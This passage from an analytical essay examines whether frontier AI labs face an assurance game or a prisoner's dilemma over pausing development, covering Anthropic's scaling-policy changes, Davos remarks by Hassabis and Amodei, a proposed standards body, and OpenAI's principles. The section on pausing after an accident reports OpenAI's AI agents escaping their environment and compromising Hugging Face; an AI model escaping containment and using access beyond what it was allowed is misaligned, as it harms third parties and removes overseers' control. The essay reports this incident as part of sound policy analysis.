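| Anthropic has a highly capable model or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead |
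| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has contained the risk | To match or exceed those competitors' safety, and to delay until it can |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at a similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A competitor is close and cannot show that it has contained the risk | No promise to delay |

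The first row is a commitment to slow down while ahead, as in the plan Bostrom had described at Asilomar. It closely matches the leader's strategy in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where the firm in front pauses until safety research or its rival catches up.

The length of such a delay would depend on the size of Anthropic's lead. Suppose Anthropic is eight months ahead and considers anything over three months significant. If it stops completely while its closest competitor continues, it can delay for five months. If the safety work needs a year, Anthropic would resume development with seven months of that work unfinished. Anthropic did not define a significant lead, and it would judge for itself whether it still had one.

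The second row is more revealing because a less scrupulous lab could gain ground by being careless if every competitor were careful. Anthropic promised not to do that, and to accept delay if it needed time to match the others. Before 2023, no lab leader had compared restraint by everyone with racing alone. Anthropic also stated a condition, a trigger and a belief about what others would do, so its promise comes closer than any earlier one to showing that a lab is in an assurance game.

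But the condition is hard to meet. Anthropic wants strong evidence about all the competitors that have such a model or soon will. If strong evidence means 90 percent confidence, and the competitors behave independently, Anthropic would need to be about 97 percent sure of each of three competitors, or about 98 percent sure of each of five. A lab with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0 needs to be only 67 percent sure that all the others will hold back. Anthropic either thinks it would be much worse off if it held back alone, or has set a condition that makes it easy to refuse to slow down.

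The lab does have a reason for setting a high standard, since it admitted that it often wouldn't have enough information to know which situation applied. It hoped that developers would invest in showing one another what they were doing. A lab in an assurance game should behave this way, because better information could persuade it to hold back.

### Why Anthropic changed its promise

Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* presents the change as a retreat under competitive pressure. It quotes the sentence about a significant lead but not the promise to match careful competitors. Tegmark told Axios that the companies had stalled broad regulation for years and so were responsible for the race they now complained about. "All of [the AI labs] succumb to the incentives," he said. He thought Anthropic was the most striking example because it had talked most about safety.

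Anthropic's explanation was only partly about competitors. It also wrote that its tests had become hard to interpret. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those results didn't show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies finished only after more powerful models had come out. Anthropic said that federal policy had also turned towards competitiveness and growth, and that some of the protections it had planned for later models might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that stopping the most capable state hackers from stealing a model was not currently possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

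The last point is a reason not to treat the whole change as evidence about the race. A company that promises something impossible has to revise the promise or stop operating, whatever its rivals do. Anthropic could have kept the promise nominally by defining the later safeguards weakly enough to meet easily, but it said it had decided against this. Still, the original promise was meant to cover this situation, since Anthropic had said it would pause if adequate safeguards were impossible.

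Either game could explain the change. A lab in a prisoner's dilemma would drop a voluntary promise once keeping it threatened its position. A lab in an assurance game would replace an unconditional promise with a conditional one if it had come to expect its rivals to race. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors supports the second explanation only weakly, because Anthropic has not yet had to give anything up to keep it.

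In April 2026 Anthropic (2026) added that it remained free to pause whenever it thought appropriate. By July its *Responsible Scaling Policy* went slightly further, stating that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even in situations the appendix did not cover. Those include the last row of the table, where a careless competitor is close. A promise to consider pausing obliges Anthropic to do very little, but it means the February policy can't be read as a declaration that Anthropic would never stop alone.

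The July version also limits arguments like OpenAI's about marginal risk. If a decision to go ahead relies heavily on the claim that other companies' models are already dangerous, Anthropic's chief executive, its board and the trust that appoints most of the board must all approve the risk report. Anthropic must also describe how its competitors affected its assessment and what it has done to encourage regulation. These checks are all internal, but Anthropic also requires an outside review when a highly capable model is involved and the public report leaves out important information.

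### When Anthropic refused the Pentagon

At about the same time, Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department showed what could happen when one lab held back alone. Axios reports that the company refused to let the department use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The department cut its use of Claude and labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks.

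OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's safety concerns, while critics said the agreement allowed broad military use, including surveillance of Americans. OpenAI may have thought its terms protected against the same abuses. If so, it wasn't taking advantage of Anthropic's restraint. But Anthropic would still have seen these events as a warning that its main competitor would take whatever it gave up for safety.

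The dispute was about how customers use AI, not how fast labs develop it, so it is only indirect evidence about a pause. It also hurt Anthropic less than it might have, as its app rose to the top of Apple's download chart in the following days. If customers reward restraint, a lab can gain more than it expects from holding back alone, so it needs less trust that its rivals will do the same. But customers are less likely to reward a research delay that they don't see.

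### Hassabis and Amodei at Davos

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if every other major AI company agreed to one, so that regulation and society could catch up. "I think so," he said.

The journalist Robert Wright quoted the exchange in his newsletter, which New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reprints. Hassabis went on to say he had always dreamed that researchers would collaborate as AGI approached, perhaps in an international equivalent of CERN. He said the best minds would "do the final steps in a very rigorous scientific way", with philosophers, social scientists and economists involved.

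Chang asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if everyone else had agreed to one, which removed the risk of being the only one to stop. Under that condition, a lab in an assurance game would pause too, while a lab in a prisoner's dilemma would keep going and win. Hassabis said he would advocate a pause, though he was answering a hypothetical question, not promising what Google would do. No earlier question had come as close to testing which of the two games he was in.

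Wright pointed out that this was easy to say, because nobody expected all the others to agree soon. Hassabis had made the same point, saying that a pause by one company, one country or even the whole West would be "no use unless the whole world agrees", at least on minimum standards. In 2017 he had wanted an agreement only among the most capable groups. His condition was now much harder to meet, partly because there were more capable groups, some of them Chinese.

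Hassabis also appeared on stage with Amodei at Davos. According to the World Economic Forum's machine-generated transcript, Hassabis saw a 50 percent chance that AI would have all human cognitive abilities by the end of the decade. Amodei thought AI might be better than people at everything in one or two years, perhaps a little longer. Hassabis said it might be good to have "a slightly slower pace" than either of them predicted, so that society could get this right, but that this would take coordination. Amodei said he would prefer Hassabis's timeline too.

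The moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of The Economist, told Amodei that he could just slow down. Amodei said he couldn't, because of "geopolitical adversaries building the same technology at a similar pace", and that an agreement with them would be very hard to enforce. He wanted the United States to stop selling advanced chips to China. He said the race would then be between him and Hassabis, and he was "very confident that we can work out" that competition.

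People who talk publicly about a pause usually don't say what they expect their rivals to do. Amodei named a rival he trusted, Hassabis, and a group he didn't. If he meant it, he probably thought Hassabis was likely enough to hold back that, in an assurance game between the two of them, Amodei's best choice would be to hold back too.

But the race had more than two American competitors, and Amodei did not mention OpenAI, which he had left because he worried about how it was developing AI. Suppose he was 95 percent sure that Hassabis would hold back and 60 percent sure that Altman would. If their decisions were independent, the chance of both holding back would be 57 percent, below the two-thirds required with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0. Adding xAI and Meta would reduce it further.

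Stopping chip sales would also have done Anthropic little harm, since Nvidia would have lost the sales and Chinese developers the computing power. Like Altman's 2015 wish to slow down the bad guys, it would hold back the other side first. Amodei was still right that an agreement is easier to reach if the labs outside it are far behind. But his offer to slow down would take effect only after the government stopped the sales, and the Trump administration at the time wanted to sell more chips to China.

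At the same session, Hassabis said Google had caught up with its competitors through intensity, focus and a "startup mentality", and that his lab was getting used to putting new models into products faster. This is consistent with his wish for a slower race, since a lab can sincerely want one and still speed up for fear of falling behind. But a competitor watching Google would have seen it accelerate.

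At the end of the session, Minton Beddoes suggested that everyone should hope AGI took longer. Hassabis replied, "I would prefer that. I think that would be better for the world." She told the two men that they could do something about it.

### Hassabis names the game

In May 2026 Hassabis told Jonathan Levin, the president of Stanford University, that the labs were in a prisoner's dilemma (transcript in McDowell 2026). He said that lab leaders discussed safety with one another and that nobody wanted a catastrophe, but that making a product safer takes longer than simply releasing it, so "a defector has some advantage".

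If he meant the term strictly, this would contradict his answer at Davos. But people often use the term for any race that leaves everyone worse off, and the advantage he described exists in both games. In the assurance game with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, a lab that races against a careful rival gets 3 while the rival gets 0, but the lab would have got 4 by holding back too. We can't tell which game Hassabis had in mind without knowing whether he thought the racing lab also did better than it would have by holding back.

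Hassabis may have been describing companies' interests, but giving his own preference at Davos. He called the race between companies "pretty life or death for them". A company that might not survive coming second can be in a prisoner's dilemma even if the scientist who runs its lab is not. Alphabet is less likely to fail that way than Anthropic or OpenAI because it has other profitable businesses, but Hassabis still cannot commit it to a pause by himself.

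Hassabis also told Levin that, with a magic wand, he would have built AGI in a research facility like CERN, where the best scientists criticised one another's ideas and made sure they understood each step. AGI might then have taken ten years longer. Meanwhile, researchers would have used parts of the work to build specialised systems like AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, so that patients could get new medicines before AGI arrived.

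This addresses his main worry about a pause. In 2022 he told Fry that he would be extremely worried about humanity's problems if AI were not coming. If specialised systems can deliver many of the benefits, waiting for AGI means giving up less, and mutual restraint becomes more worthwhile.

It fits less easily with what Hassabis had told Mallaby after the pause letter, when he warned that chips would keep improving during a ten-year moratorium until a programmer in a garage could restart the race. A ten-year delay at a CERN for AI would give that programmer the same ten years. Hassabis could reply that the facility's scientists would keep working and so stay ahead, whereas a moratorium would stop everyone. But that is true only if the facility attracts most of the leading researchers and no well-funded rival starts up outside it. DeepMind's hope for a single project had failed for that reason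 in 2015.

### A standards body that could coordinate a slowdown

Hassabis told Levin that regulation was usually too slow for AI and that he would soon have a proposal. In July 2026 he published it as *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, in which he called on the United States to set up a standards body for the most capable models. He based the design on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government oversight. Industry would provide most of the money, and the board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.

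At first, labs would voluntarily share new models with the body up to 30 days before release. The body would test them for dangerous skills, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for signs of deception. Once the tests proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The rules could cover models from any country, including models that anyone can download.

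Near the end of the proposal, Hassabis wrote that the system could become stricter if necessary, "including coordinating a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs". He had talked about time for verification in 2017 and a pause in 2022, but now he proposed an organisation that could arrange a slowdown. He also partly answered his own 2023 question about who would monitor a pause.

Hassabis left open what would trigger the slowdown, how long it would last and whether a lab could refuse. Whether a lab could refuse matters because monitoring would be enough only in an assurance game. In a prisoner's dilemma, a lab would leave the agreement unless the penalty for leaving outweighed the gain. Losing access to the American market could easily be a large enough penalty, but Hassabis proposed it for models that fail the tests, not for labs that refuse to slow down. A Chinese lab that sells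 little in America would have less to lose under either rule.

Tests before release would also miss a lab that keeps its best model to itself and uses it to speed up its own research. The lab could get further ahead without submitting anything for testing. Anthropic had chosen this kind of acceleration as the trigger for its promises about competitors. To coordinate a slowdown, the standards body would need to see what labs were training as well as what they planned to sell.

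Hassabis had spent months discussing the plan with the Trump administration, European officials and other lab leaders, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*. He told Axios that the other major lab leaders agreed in broad terms that the industry needed to move in this direction, and that he wanted the body to start work by the end of the year. Amodei had already called for an agency like the one that regulates American aviation, with the power to block unsafe models. The two proposals differed mainly in who would hold the power. But a lab can support tests it expects to pass, so wide support for testing doesn't show that the other leaders had agreed to the sentence about a slowdown.

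He told Axios that within 18 months, open-source models that no government controlled could have today's most dangerous cyber capabilities and pose more serious biological and nuclear threats. If he was right, a slowdown that covered only the American labs could lose much of its value in that time, because others would have caught up. That may be why he wanted the rules to cover both open and foreign models.

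Labs had recently been given a reason to prefer fixed rules. In June, an export-control order froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release. Hoping to avoid the same treatment, OpenAI agreed to limit its GPT-5.6 model at launch to partners the government had vetted. Axios reports that OpenAI released the model publicly in July after testing with the Commerce Department.

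OpenAI held back a product to avoid a penalty, which a lab would do in either game. Its rival Anthropic had stopped offering a product shortly before, but not by choice, so this was not a case of one lab responding to another's restraint. The episode does show that the US government could make the leading labs delay a release within weeks when it wanted to, although lab leaders had often treated a government role as a distant possibility.

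### OpenAI's principles and the Charter

On 26 April 2026, OpenAI published *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which lists democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. It does not repeat the 2018 Charter's promise to stop competing with a careful project, and assist it instead, if that project came close to AGI before OpenAI did.

He did write that OpenAI expected periods when it would need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to make sure that they had solved serious alignment, safety or societal problems "before proceeding further with our work". Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend.

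Altman's statement is weaker than the 2018 Charter because it describes an expectation rather than a commitment. It also gives no trigger like the Charter's better-than-even chance of success within two years. But it covers a case the Charter left out. Altman expected that if OpenAI led the race and had a serious unsolved safety problem, it would stop and work on the problem with its rivals.

The sentence is compatible with an assurance game, in which labs prefer to stop together, but Altman did not say what OpenAI would do if the other labs refused to join. It might wait for them, solve the problem alone or decide that it had to continue. OpenAI would also presumably decide whether a problem was serious and whether the companies had sufficiently solved it.

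The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* reports the sentence about joint work but does not mention the Charter. OpenAI had not publicly withdrawn its old promise, though readers might assume it had from the new statement alone. Its website still carried the full Charter, including the clause, on 24 June 2026. Altman promised to be transparent about when and why OpenAI's operating principles changed, but he didn't explain how the new principles related to the old ones. If an employee invoked the clause by pointing to the website, a manager could still cite the newer statement against it.

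By then, expert forecasts differed on whether any lab was close enough to AGI to trigger the clause. If Amodei was right that AI might surpass people at everything within one or two years, at least one lab probably had a better-than-even chance of building AGI within the Charter's two-year limit. On Hassabis's estimate of a 50 percent chance within five years, no lab did, because the chance in the first two years would be only about 24 percent, assuming the same chance each year.

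OpenAI could also argue that the clause didn't apply because no competitor was ahead. When it released GPT-6 Astra in early September, its leaders openly talked about the arrival of AGI, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. If a company thinks it will be first, it has no competitor to assist, so Altman's new sentence about joint work matters more than the old clause.

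Altman hinted at how he now viewed caution when he said that OpenAI's nervousness about releasing GPT-2, a 2019 language model, was in retrospect "a misplaced worry". But he thought the experience had led OpenAI to its strategy of releasing models step by step and learning from how people used them. The lesson is fair for a weak model whose dangers turned out to be small. It is less helpful for deciding when to stop, because a lab that treats each harmless release as a reason to make the next one will keep going until a release causes harm.

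### Pausing after an accident

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped the environment where the company was running them and compromised Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Axios reports that OpenAI responded by pausing parts of its frontier-model development. The pause was a sacrifice in a close race, and more than any leading lab had publicly offered in response to the 2023 pause letter.

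But a pause after an accident is weak evidence of how a lab ranks mutual restraint. A company that discovers it can't control its own systems has more reason to stop, whatever its rivals do, because continuing might lose it customers, bring lawsuits or cause a worse accident. Even a lab that cared only about winning could stop for a while to fix the problem.

Matching a rival's restraint is different. Suppose OpenAI pauses after an accident, and Google, whose own systems are working well, pauses to match it. Google would be giving up a chance to get ahead, as a player would in an assurance game but not in a prisoner's dilemma. OpenAI could make it easier for Google to match the pause by announcing what it had stopped, for how long, and what it would want from others before extending the pause. A rival has little to respond to if the pause is partial and outsiders can't check its limits.

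The accident made OpenAI's staff more willing to question the pace in public. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, wrote in early September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He also called it absurd to race regardless of the consequences, given the stakes.

On a plain reading, Pachocki was describing the situation Altman had written his April sentence for. A serious alignment problem was unsolved, and OpenAI's chief scientist thought every lab shared it. But "for much longer" could include some more time at full speed, and he did not say how much. OpenAI was still moving quickly while it discussed how to slow down. Within days of Astra's release, it announced that it had built what it called an automated research intern, and that an unreleased model more powerful than Astra had proved one of mathematics'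 seven Millennium Prize problems.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that he was leaving because he thought Anthropic and OpenAI were both racing to build systems that would be difficult or impossible to control. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with him about the danger and put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. Hubinger believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

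In the simple model where catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a lab that puts the risk at 11 percent is barely in an assurance game. It would need to be about 90 percent sure that its rival would hold back before holding back itself, compared with 44 percent if it put the risk at 20 percent. Even researchers who are frightened of AGI could therefore disagree about whether their company should stop first. Hubinger's estimate covers everything that might go wrong in a decade, whereas the model uses the risk from a single race.

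Some of the companies' political work conflicted with these promises. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, accused technology companies of publicly supporting one thing while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in states including Massachusetts. OpenAI said it was working on safeguards that governments did not yet require, including a formal policy for reporting serious AI incidents to the public. Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, said the lack of such a policy was the big issue and that OpenAI was not the only company without one.

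Outside audits would give competitors some of the information about one another that they need in an assurance game, so a lab that wants others to trust its restraint has a reason to accept imperfect audits. A company can have honest objections to a badly written state law, but OpenAI's opposition to audits is still evidence that it valued that trust less than avoiding the rules. We would also expect this opposition if some of its public support for regulation was for show.

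Hassabis's plan depended on the US government, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in early September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead on AI.

Bessent's first claim was about trust, and his second was about what America would lose by stopping alone. That potential loss makes the trust problem much harder to solve. If restraint alone has a payoff of −20 instead of 0 in the assurance game, a country needs to be about 96 percent sure that its rival will hold back, instead of 67 percent. Inspections would have to be extremely reliable to provide that much confidence. A standards body overseen by the US government could still test models, but to coordinate a slowdown it would need the support of officials who thought a pause meant losing to China.
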